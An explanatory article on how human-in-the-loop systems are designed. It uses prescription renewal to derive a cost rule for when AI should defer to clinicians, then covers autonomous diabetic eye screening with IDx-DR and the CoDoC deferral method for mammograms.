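# Human-in-the-loop systems: how they are designed and where they are used instead of full autonomy

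## What a human-in-the-loop system is and when it should ask

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine proposes a decision or action, and a person must decide the case before the machine's output takes effect. In a fully autonomous system, the output takes effect without anyone deciding or watching the individual case. A human-on-the-loop system falls between the two: the machine acts first, and a person watches, audits or can stop it. Designers use these arrangements in medicine, finance, cybersecurity, manufacturing and vehicle control. The same terms are also used in the debate over weapons. In 2012, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch classified weapon systems by whether a person must start an attack, can abort one, or has no part in it.

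Designers usually keep a person in the loop when the model has low confidence, meaning it assigns its own answer a low probability of being right, or when an error would have serious consequences. A short formula combines the two conditions, so high stakes alone don't determine whether a person is needed.

### One prescription, three arrangements

A patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure has nearly run out and asks the clinic for a repeat prescription for three months. Before the pharmacy hands over the tablets, a person or a program has to check that the dose matches the last prescription, that no newer drug interacts with them, and that the patient has had the kidney test required for this drug. In this example, the clinic has a model that runs these checks on the patient's record.

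With a human in the loop, the model drafts the prescription and puts it in a clinician's queue. The clinician checks the record and signs, changes or rejects the draft before anything goes to the pharmacy. With a human on the loop, the model sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician reviews all or a sample of the day's renewals that evening and cancels the bad ones. Under full autonomy, the model sends the prescription and nobody reviews that patient's renewal, though the clinic may still monitor monthly totals.

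All three arrangements can use the same software with the same error rate. They differ in how much can happen before a person sees a mistake. A clinician in the loop spends a minute correcting a wrong prescription renewal before it takes effect, whereas a clinician on the loop sees it at the evening audit, when the patient may already have taken the first tablet.

In a human-in-the-loop system, the output cannot take effect until a person authorises that case. The easiest way to check this for a system that renews prescriptions is to consider what happens if the clinician does nothing, because she is ill or her queue is too long. If the prescription waits, she is in the loop. If it goes out anyway, she is at most on the loop, and only if someone looks at individual renewals as they go out or afterwards.

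Under this test, a system that sends each prescription after an hour unless a doctor objects has a human on the loop rather than in it, because silence counts as consent. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identifies only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm analysed laboratory data and prescribed an immunosuppressant against graft-versus-host disease, subject to a physician's veto. Whether the trial had a human in the loop depends on what happened when the physician stayed silent. A doctor who signs a protocol letting software renew every blood-pressure drug within set limits is not in the loop, because she has authorised a class of cases rather than each renewal.

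The test also counts a doctor as in the loop if she clicks "approve" on forty drafts without opening any of them, because each draft needed her click. It requires her to have authority over the drafts but not to read them. Meaningful review is a stricter standard, which some legislators have begun to define as review of the individual output, before it takes effect, by someone with the time, information and authority to change it.

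*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions. Its in-the-loop example is an alert that a hospital patient may be deteriorating, which a clinician reviews before treating the patient. Its on-the-loop example is a conversational program that handles routine outreach to patients, while staff review selected conversations later. Its "automated" category stops slightly short of full autonomy because people still handle some cases. For example, a program that extracts billing data from medical charts finishes most charts alone and passes on those that meet preset criteria.

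Handing a case to a person in this way is called deferral, or escalation when it happens in live use. A system that defers is autonomous for the cases it keeps and has a human in the loop for the cases it hands over, so its overall autonomy depends on how many cases it hands over and which ones. LaRocco and colleagues go further, arguing that a prescribing system which abstains at low confidence and exposes its reasoning for audit resembles heavily supervised decision support more than an autonomous agent. That is true of a system that hands over a third of its cases, but harder to defend for one that hands over one in a thousand.

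### Five levels of clinical autonomy

A hospital that has to write down what each piece of software may do needs more than three categories. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November, proposes five levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the blood-pressure tablets.

| Level | Name | What the software does with a renewal request |
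|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the drug history and the last kidney test |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends renewing or refusing; the clinician writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription and holds it until a clinician authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the prescription, within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment over months and adjusts it as results arrive |

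At A2, the software starts to prepare actions that a person can release with a click. Liu and Liu require this authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. From A3, the software acts without anyone authorising the particular case at the time. Liu and Liu call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary, and it coincides with the test above. Up to A2, nothing reaches the patient unless a person authorises it. At A3 and A4, the clinic has a human on the loop if somebody watches individual cases, and full autonomy if nobody does.

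A level applies to one task and one action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The same program might be at A2 for new prescriptions and A3 for repeats. The level also doesn't measure how much the software influences the decision, which Liu and Liu describe separately. An A1 program whose advice clinicians follow 99% of the time may influence more treatment than an A3 program that only books blood tests.

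Other schemes divide at the same point. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition at Level 3, where the system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. Utah's draft law of November 2026 also sorts clinical software by whether a clinician decides before action is taken, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Agreement among people who design scales is fairly weak evidence that the scales work, though. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether different people would give the same system the same level and whether the scheme affects care. They also say that higher levels are optional and that a hospital may have good reason to keep a system at A1 or A2 permanently.

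Graded scales of this sort go back to undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms, which could work at depths where divers risked their lives. Computers had become small enough to take over short stretches of the work, such as unscrewing a nut, and engineers needed a way to describe how much of the work they were handing over. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of turning it over to the computer to carry out. At level 10 the computer does the job if it decides the job needs doing, and informs the person only if it decides to. The line between in the loop and on the loop, which now also separates A2 from A3, falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries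 it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.

### People who train the model and people who decide cases

Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" in another sense, which is easily confused with this one. In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review with a core of 134 studies, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) apply the term to any human input that affects how a model is developed, deployed, supervised or governed, including input from people who never see a live case.

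Active learning is one example. Suppose the clinic holds 100,000 old renewal requests and can pay pharmacists to label only 500 of them as safe or unsafe. A random 500 would mostly be easy requests that the model already gets right. An active-learning algorithm instead picks the requests where the model's predictions have the lowest confidence, has the pharmacists label them, retrains the model on their answers and picks again. This uses the pharmacists' time on the labels that change the model most. Lazaros and colleagues date the formal methods to the 1990s.

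Chatbot developers widely use another human-in-the-loop method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developers turn those preferences into a reward function (a formula that scores new answers). They then train the model further to favour answers that score highly. People contribute judgements of quality in this method, rather than the labels they usually provide in active learning.

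When a hospital, an insurer or a regulator asks whether there is a human in the loop, it is asking how the system operates, not how it was trained. A model trained on a million human ratings may still send every prescription without human review, while one trained only on records, without human ratings, may need a person's signature before it can release any prescription.

Active learning and deferral are easy to confuse because both pick out cases in which the model has low confidence. Active learning uses these cases to improve the model, while deferral sends them to a clinician to protect the current patient from the model's mistakes. One review can serve both purposes if the clinic keeps the clinician's decision on a deferred case and later trains the model on it.

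### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

Having a clinician review every case takes time from other work, and clinicians make mistakes too, so this policy may be less cautious for the patient than it looks. A rule for when the machine should defer to a clinician has to weigh the machine's likely error against the clinician's likely error and the time the review would take.

Four quantities are enough. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its answer, so that 1 − *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong answer, *c* the cost of having a person review the case, and *e* the probability that the person gets it wrong. If the machine decides alone, the average cost over many such cases is (1 − *p*)*C*. If a person decides, the clinic pays for the review every time and for a wrong answer some of the time, which comes to *c* + *eC*. Handing the case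 over is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *c* + *eC*

and dividing both sides by *C* gives the rule:

**1 − *p* > *e* + *c*/*C***

The idea comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines for recognising printed characters in the 1950s. Chow let the machine decline to name a character, which is now called the reject option. His paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections. The best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error and a rejection each are. The rule above is the same as Chow's when *e* is zero, but it adds this term for human error because the person who receives the case can also be wrong.

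Suppose the clinician errs on 2% of renewals and a review costs $50. If a wrong renewal costs $10,000, roughly the price of a hospital stay, then *c*/*C* is 0.005 and the right-hand side is 0.025, so the machine should decide alone only above 97.5% confidence. If a wrong renewal costs $500, perhaps for an extra appointment and a wasted box of tablets, then *c*/*C* is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.12, so the threshold falls to 88%.

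If the model is 95% confident about a request and an error costs $10,000, letting the model decide costs $500 on average. Review costs $250 on average, which is $50 for the review itself plus $200 for the clinician's 2% chance of error, so the request should go to the clinician. If an error costs only $500, the model's decision costs $25 on average and review costs $60, so the model should decide.

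The table keeps the 2% and the $50 and changes only the cost of an error.

| Cost of an error | Review cost as a share of it | Machine decides alone above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 48% confidence |
| $500 | 10% | 88% |
| $1,000 | 5% | 93% |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.05% | 97.95% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.005% | 97.995% |

In the top row, the system never requests a review. On a yes-or-no question, its confidence in the answer it prefers is always at least 50%, which is above the 48% threshold, so a review would always cost more than it saves. Further down, the threshold rises quickly and then levels off. It rises by less than half a percentage point between an error costing $10,000 and one costing $1,000,000, because it is approaching 98%, the clinician's accuracy.

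As *C* grows, the cost of review becomes negligible and the rule reduces to 1 − *p* > *e*. When the stakes are high, the system should therefore ask only if the person is less likely than the model to be wrong about this case. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of error on a request, the clinician has a 2% chance, and a mistake would cost $1,000,000. The expected cost is $10,000 if the model decides and $20,050 if the clinician does, including $50 for the review. Adding the clinician doubles the expected harm, and higher stakes would widen the gap.

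That result conflicts with a common piece of advice. Lazaros and colleagues write that high-stakes applications usually require a person in the loop, or a person with power over the system's goals and constraints, while monitoring may be enough when little is at stake. Under the rule, high stakes justify involving a person only where people are the better judges. They often are, and a high *C* is then a strong reason to consult them.

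One fair reply is that a reviewer usually sees the machine's draft and adds what she knows, rather than replacing the machine outright. The algebra still holds, but *e* should be the error rate of the clinician and the machine together, which may be lower than the rate of either alone. Some people also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. Lazaros and colleagues report the view that moral judgement and accountability should stay with people however capable machines become. The rule does not refute this view, because it considers only the consequences of mistakes and the effort of review.

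The formula also helps in choosing between keeping a person in the loop and on the loop. If staff can easily undo a mistake, such as a wrongly booked appointment but not a dose the patient has already taken, then *C* is little more than the effort of catching and correcting it, and it makes sense for the system to act first. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise concludes that, for software that carries out clinical work, oversight matters most before high-consequence or irreversible actions and much less as a nominal last check.

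Prescribers' preferences partly fit this reasoning. LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority whether they would support AI prescribing without sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it when the patient's condition was not complex and 14% when it was. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. This ordering fits a rule in which *C* matters. The low overall support is harder to interpret because the respondents came mostly from one university-associated hospital system and the survey measured opinion, not the error rates of clinicians or AI.

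### What the rule takes for granted

The formula treats *p* as the true probability that the machine is right. This is valid only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. However, LaRocco and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks are systematically miscalibrated and that large language models in particular are overconfident.

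Suppose an overconfident model reports 99% confidence on a group of renewals but is right on only 95% of them, with an error again costing $10,000. Because 99% clears the 97.5% threshold, the rule leaves these decisions to the machine. Each one costs $500 on average, when a review would have cost $250. Underconfidence also wastes money. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right 99% of the time, the clinic pays $250 for a review when the machine's decision would have cost $100 on average.

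In the survey, 67.4% of clinicians would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism for escalating doubtful cases. The clinicians also rated two agents against one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the agent with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 in the usual way, they considered uncalibrated escalation more dangerous than no escalation, perhaps because people are less careful when they expect the agent to flag doubtful cases.

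A hospital can check calibration before it relies on the model. Poursoltan and colleagues describe silent deployment, in which the model runs on live cases and staff log its outputs without showing them to anyone who treats patients. Comparing those outputs with what happened shows how accurate *p* is. Accuracy is harder to measure after launch. If the model flags patients as high risk and doctors then save them, the model looks wrong even though the system is working.

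The rule also requires *e*, the human error rate, and hospitals often know less about their clinicians' error rates than about their software's. Staff commonly assume the human answer is correct and count every disagreement as a machine error. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI systems that extracted hospital quality measures from records, where human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors. A clinic that counted all such disagreements as machine errors would overstate 1 − *p* and understate *e*, and both mistakes would lead it to send people too many cases.

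The *e* in the formula is the clinician's chance of error on the cases that reach her, which are the ones that were hard for the machine, so an average error rate is not enough either. LaRocco and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may be uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case, where the evidence supports more than one treatment and does not clearly favour any. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which was trained on too few similar patients.

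The same confidence can call for opposite decisions in the two situations. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of two patients, a mistake would cost $10,000, and a clinician's review costs $50. Review then saves money on average only if the clinician's error rate is below 9.5%. The model is unsure about the first patient because two drugs suit him about equally well. A clinician may be wrong as often as the model in that case, so review would not be worth $50. The second patient has a rare disorder that barely appears in the training records, and a specialist who knows it errs 2% of the time, so review is well worth the cost. Because a confidence score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, some researchers train a system to predict when a clinician will do better than the model, as well as when the model is unsure.

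The last assumption is that the reviewer's judgement is her own. People tend to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should lead them to reject it, a tendency known as automation bias, and the rule shows what it costs. Suppose that on a fraction *a* of cases the clinician simply adopts the machine's answer, and on the rest she judges independently with error rate *e*. Her overall error rate becomes *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. Putting that into the rule in place of *e* and rearranging gives

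1 − *p* > *e* + *c*/((1 − *a*)*C*)

which is the old rule with a dearer review. If she adopts the answer half the time, each $50 review costs as much as a $100 review by an independent reader, and with $10,000 at stake the threshold drops from 97.5% to 97%. If she adopts it nine times in ten, the threshold drops to 93%. If she always adopts it, review never pays at any stakes, because the clinic is buying a signature.

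Designers can protect the reviewer's independence by controlling when she sees the machine's answer. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician examines the case before seeing the AI's output, from a concurrent one, in which she sees the output from the start. The sequential workflow secures one independent judgement but takes more of the clinician's time, so it lowers *a* and raises *c*. LaRocco and colleagues would withhold the recommendation when the model's uncertainty is epistemic, because any recommendation would then lack a sound basis. Their respondents partly agreed. For an ambiguous case, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options and 15.3% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. For an unfamiliar case, the share who wanted no recommendation rose to 46.9%, the largest group but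 not a majority.

This test treats each case separately and assumes that a reviewer is always free. Lazaros and colleagues note that badly designed automation can overwhelm operators with alerts and make their performance worse, so *e* rises with the number of cases a clinic hands over. A threshold that looks right for one request may send too many to review when there are five hundred a day. If the clinic has time for only fifty reviews, it should spend them on the cases where review saves most, which are those with the largest value of (1 − *p* − *e*)*C* − *c*. Some requests that pass the test will still not be reviewed.

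Somebody also has to choose *C*. The formula turns the weight given to a patient's harm into a threshold, so a company that sets the threshold has also set that weight, even if it never writes it down. When LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians who should bear primary responsibility for the threshold, no single party was chosen by a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies with several kinds of member together drew 59.5%, while 5.3% chose the companies that make the AI.

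## Diabetic eye screening without a doctor's reading

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. It analyses photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, without a clinician reading them. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, IDx, is now Digital Diagnostics and sells the program as LumineticsCore.

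Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but people often notice nothing in the early stages, when treatment works best. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye exams for everyone with diabetes. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of US patients keep to the schedule. Most of them do visit a family doctor, but the clinic usually has nobody who can check a retina for the disease.

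### A visit step by step

Suppose a woman with diabetes sees her family doctor for a routine check. She is over 22 and has never been diagnosed with retinopathy, so the FDA's authorisation of the program covers her. A medical assistant seats her at a retinal camera and takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The assistant needs no background in eye care. In the trial that led to authorisation, the operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.

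The assistant sends the four pictures to a server, where one algorithm checks that they show the right area and that focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If they fail, the assistant finds out within seconds and retakes them. The trial's protocol allowed three attempts, then drops to widen the pupils, then three more attempts. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

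A second algorithm analyses the pictures that pass. It has separate detectors for the damage that eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines their outputs into one result. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), that result is one of two fixed messages, either positive with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, or negative with an instruction to screen her again in 12 months. If the pictures are still too poor after the drops, the patient gets no result, and the clinic should retest or refer her.

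Patients who get a positive result or no result go to an eye doctor, who examines them and decides on any treatment. The software's result is therefore final only when it clears a patient. In the trial, it cleared 581 of 852 patients (68%), flagged 238 and gave no result for 33. The family doctor passes on the result and arranges the referral, but doesn't check the reading.

### The pivotal trial

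Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults at ten US primary-care practices between January and July 2017. They judged the software against a standard based on better pictures than its own. After the software had produced its output, an expert photographer took stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of each patient's retina, and a scan measured the retina's thickness to reveal swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's results.

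The software gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 patients whom the centre could grade. It flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After small statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test flags) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test clears) was 90.7%.

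Both figures beat the trial's preset targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the sensitivity result is less secure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could lie below the target, and the formal test only had to rule out 75%. IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff is an investor in the company and one of its directors. An outside firm kept the software and results from IDx until the end, so it would have been hard for that financial interest to change the numbers.

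The number of patients these percentages affect depends on how common the disease is. About 24% of the trial's patients had it, partly because recruiters began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Of the 500 patients they recruited without this targeting, 97 (19%) had it. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients who get a result.

| Patients with the disease | Correctly referred | Missed | Needlessly referred | Share of referrals with the disease |
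|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 20% | 174 | 26 | 74 | 70% |
| 30% | 262 | 38 | 65 | 80% |

At 20%, the software clears about 750 people, of whom 26 have the disease. Most of those 26 would have a milder form. In the trial, the software flagged every patient at the more advanced stages, including all 16 with the most severe form. It was weaker at detecting swelling at the centre of the retina, missing 3 of the 19 patients whose scans showed it.

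Eye doctors also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies that measured ophthalmologists against the same grading standard and found sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved other patients, so the comparison is rough, but even at 73% sensitivity a doctor would miss 54 of the 200 people with the disease.

### Why the FDA accepted a diagnosis without a reader

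The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, relies on both the accuracy figures and what happens after an error. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye doctor for an exam that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. Nobody starts treatment based on the software's result alone. A miss is more serious because it can delay treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the next screening offers another chance to find it. Both kinds of error therefore have a fairly low *C* in the cost rule.

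Repeat screening protects patients less than it would if each year's result were independent. In that case, the 12.8% chance of a miss would fall to 1.6% after two screenings, but the software usually gives the same patient the same result. IDx tested it on 24 people, photographing each of them ten times with different operators and two cameras, and 23 of them got the same result every time. A patient whose damage lies outside the photographed area will probably get another all-clear the next year, unless the disease has spread. The second screening helps mainly because the disease has had a year to become more visible.

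The FDA's other safeguard is harder to accept. In its summary, the agency counts on some patients whose disease the software misses to have their annual eye exam as usual, where a doctor may find it. But the main argument for the software is that most patients skip that exam, and an all-clear from the family doctor's clinic might give them another reason to skip it.

Because IDx-DR answers a single yes-or-no question, one trial could test both answers, but the software can also miss other diseases. In the trial, it gave a negative result to 6 of 11 patients with an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of 26 with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. An eye doctor looking at the same photographs might have mentioned these signs. According to the label, the program does not screen for glaucoma, and patients should see an eye doctor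 for that.

The maker also accepts contractual liability for the software's diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this arrangement as innovative but exceptional. Without it, a family doctor would be responsible for a reading that she isn't trained to check. Liability also gives the company that set the threshold a financial reason to worry about missed cases.

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) provides fairly direct evidence on whether a doctor's reading would have made the system safer. The study tested a version of the software for a cheaper handheld camera on 626 patients, and the Wisconsin readers graded the same handheld photographs. Measured against the fuller set of pictures, the software found the disease in 79.6% of affected eyes and the readers in 67.2%. The readers raised almost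 no false alarms, with a specificity of 99.8% against the software's 88.4%. Using them instead would have meant fewer needless referrals but more missed disease, which is a bad trade because a false alarm leads to an unneeded appointment, while a missed case can lead to loss of sight. A reader who could only cancel the software's positive results would not have found any of the cases it missed.

The handheld version takes a smaller picture, and both the software and the readers missed disease mainly because the damage lay outside the frame. Of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, the software missed 14, and the readers missed the same 14 and nine more. Per patient, the handheld version had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2%, both lower than the original's.

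Radiologists have mostly kept the final reading for themselves. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe AI as entering their work gradually, under clinicians' oversight. ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, is an exception. It reports chest X-rays that it classes as normal without a radiologist and leaves the rest for a radiologist to read. Like IDx-DR, it makes the final decision only on negative results, but fewer of the other conditions hold. Calling a chest X-ray normal is a much broader claim, because a chest X-ray can show many diseases. Patients often have one because they are already ill, and no repeat is due in twelve months, so a missed tumour may go unnoticed until it has grown. A threshold strict enough to make such misses very rare will also leave many normal X-rays for the radiologist to read.

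### What a refused photograph costs

In the American trial, 96.1% of patients got a result, but that rate depended on retakes and eye drops. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the software without either on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Only 63.4% got a result. The staff could not take a full set of pictures for 10.5%, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26.1%. Small pupils were a large part of the problem. The software could analyse pictures from only 32% of patients with pupils smaller than 3 mm. With practice, a medical student's share of rejected patients fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth.

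The German version grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Where it gave a grade, it matched the eye doctor's examination in 54.2% of patients, overstated the disease in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. Damage that the doctors overlooked could explain some of the overstatement but can't easily explain all of it, because doctors who graded the same photographs also gave lower grades than the software in 43.6% of cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* also found that the software overstated disease. Among 758 patients, IDx-DR caught 141 of the 142 who needed a referral, but it also flagged 191 who did not, which is 31% of the patients without referable disease and about three times the rate in the American trial.

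The software should give no result when a photograph is bad. Ten of the 33 patients who got no result in the American trial had more than mild disease, so guessing "negative" would have been dangerous. But each patient without a result adds work for an eye doctor. In the next table, accuracy is the same as in the American trial, the rate of disease is 20%, and only the share of patients who get no result changes.

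| Patients with no result | Referred, per 1,000 screened | Cleared by the software |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9%, as in the American trial | 278 | 722 |
| 36.6%, as in the German hospital | 524 | 476 |
| 58.3%, as in a Thai study | 687 | 313 |

In the bottom row, the clinic photographs 1,000 people and still sends more than two thirds of them to a specialist. The 58.3% is the share of images that ARDA, Google's retinopathy tool, could not grade in a 2025 study, and it is used in the table as a share of patients. The clinics in that study started using eye drops only after three months. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed that study and five others.

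Google had met this difficulty years earlier. In a 2020 field study, Emma Beede and colleagues observed the company's tool in Thai clinics, where it rejected many photographs and staff had to send those patients to a specialist. Poor lighting spoiled photographs, and slow internet connections delayed results. If the specialist is a day's travel away, a patient with healthy eyes can lose a day's wages because of a blurred photograph. If a patient who has the disease doesn't go, it remains undetected, just as it would if the tool had missed it.

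Screening has also been accurate in Thai clinics. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a national programme in which a deep-learning system screened 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. These percentages are a poor guide to how much work a system saves a clinic, which also depends on how many photographs it accepts.

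### From referral to appointment

A correct referral helps only patients who go to the appointment. In a US trial of IDx-DR in young people with diabetes, 16 of the 25 with abnormal results (64%) went. If 64% of the 174 correctly referred patients in the earlier example went, 63 people with the disease would still not see an eye doctor, more than twice the 26 whom the software missed. In another US study of IDx-DR, only 35.5% of referred patients attended within 90 days. At that rate, 112 of the 174 would not be seen within that period.

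But attendance is often worse without the software. In that second study, only 12.0% had attended when doctors read the photographs remotely. Leigh and colleagues pooled all six studies, which cover several companies' systems, and estimate that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as under the usual arrangements, though they rate the certainty of this evidence as low. The studies differed widely, and some clinics also sent reminders or phoned patients to book the appointment.

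A randomised trial in Rwanda isolates one likely cause, the delay in giving patients their results. The researchers used AI to identify patients who needed a referral, then told half of them at once and the other half three to five days later, after a person had graded the photographs. Of those told at once, 51.5% attended their referral, against 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that waiting for a human reading can make patients less likely to attend, even when the reading is accurate, because they have gone home by the time it arrives.

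The software also reaches people who would otherwise have had no eye exam. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that in the US trial with young people, the exam took five to ten minutes during a diabetes appointment. Everyone in the AI group completed it, compared with 22% of the group given a conventional referral. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* reports that at Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US hospital system, the share of patients who had their yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the software than at clinics that did not. Among Black patients, the share rose by 12.2 points at clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at clinics without it.

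In a later Johns Hopkins study, 64.9% of the 393 patients who came to the eye institute after an AI screening were African American, compared with 44.4% of the 3,352 whom doctors had referred (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities*, 2026). The difference may arise because clinics with the software serve different neighbourhoods. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) adjusted for social and medical differences and still found an association, but they call the analysis exploratory. Neither Johns Hopkins study shows whether the patients kept more of their sight.

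Few American clinics used such software in the first years after insurers got a billing code for it in 2021. Glance (2025) reports that 3,440 of 154,136 diabetic eye-imaging visits (2.2%) between 2021 and 2023 were billed under that code, which covers every company's system. The fee averaged $40.28 in 2023, more than the $29.14 for a physician's reading, but a clinic has to buy the camera and connect it to its records before earning anything. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, but that figure doesn't show how many patients each clinic screens.

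## Scans that an AI hands to a clinician when it is unsure

IDx-DR gives no result when the photographs are too poor, but when they are good it always gives one, even if the case is borderline. Other systems hand a scan to a clinician when the diagnosis itself is in doubt. A well-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. Most of the team worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in 2023.

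CoDoC decides whether to accept an existing diagnostic model's answer for a scan or have a clinician read the scan without the model's help. It bases this decision on the score the model gives the scan and makes no diagnoses itself.

### How CoDoC learns which scans to hand over

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) lists three facts a hospital needs about each past scan used to train CoDoC: the diagnostic model's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease); the clinician's opinion at the time; and whether the patient turned out to have the disease, for instance from a biopsy. CoDoC doesn't need the images or access to the model's inner workings. This makes it practical for hospitals, because regulators and manufacturers often forbid them to alter a diagnostic model.

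The diagnostic model already flags every scan that scores above a cut-off. For each score, CoDoC estimates what would change if the clinician's opinion replaced the model's.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer, and a model that clears any scan scoring below 0.5. The model cleared 500 women who scored between 0.3 and 0.5, 10 of whom had cancer. The radiologist had recalled 6 of those 10 for more tests, along with 20 of the 490 healthy women. Leaving these 500 scans to the radiologist would have raised sensitivity by 6 percentage points (6 of 100 cancers) and lowered specificity by 0.2 points (20 of 9,900 healthy women).

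Another 5,000 women scored below 0.1, and 2 of them had cancer. The radiologist had recalled 1 of the 2 and 150 of the healthy women. Handing this band to the radiologist would have raised sensitivity by 1 point and lowered specificity by 1.5 points.

Somebody has to choose how much a point of sensitivity is worth. If *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on finding disease, then for each band

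**gain from handing over = *λ* × change in sensitivity + (1 − *λ*) × change in specificity**

and the clinician gets the band if the gain is positive. With *λ* at 0.5, the first band has a gain of 2.9 points and goes to the radiologist, while the second has a small loss and stays with the model. With *λ* at 0.7, both go to the radiologist.

When a scan scores above the cut-off, the radiologist can only remove the AI's flag. Handing her the scan raises specificity if she clears a healthy woman and lowers sensitivity if she clears a woman with cancer. After training, the model usually keeps scans with very low or very high scores and hands those in between to the clinician. The limits of that middle range depend on how well the hospital's clinicians read scans at each score.

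Hospitals have few cancers at any given score, so one patient can change the result. CoDoC smooths the data by counting each past case a little towards nearby scores. An earlier method searched for the pair of cut-offs that did best on past cases, but many pairs tied for best and some of them did badly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found the two methods almost equally good with plenty of training data, but smoothing did better on a New York dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

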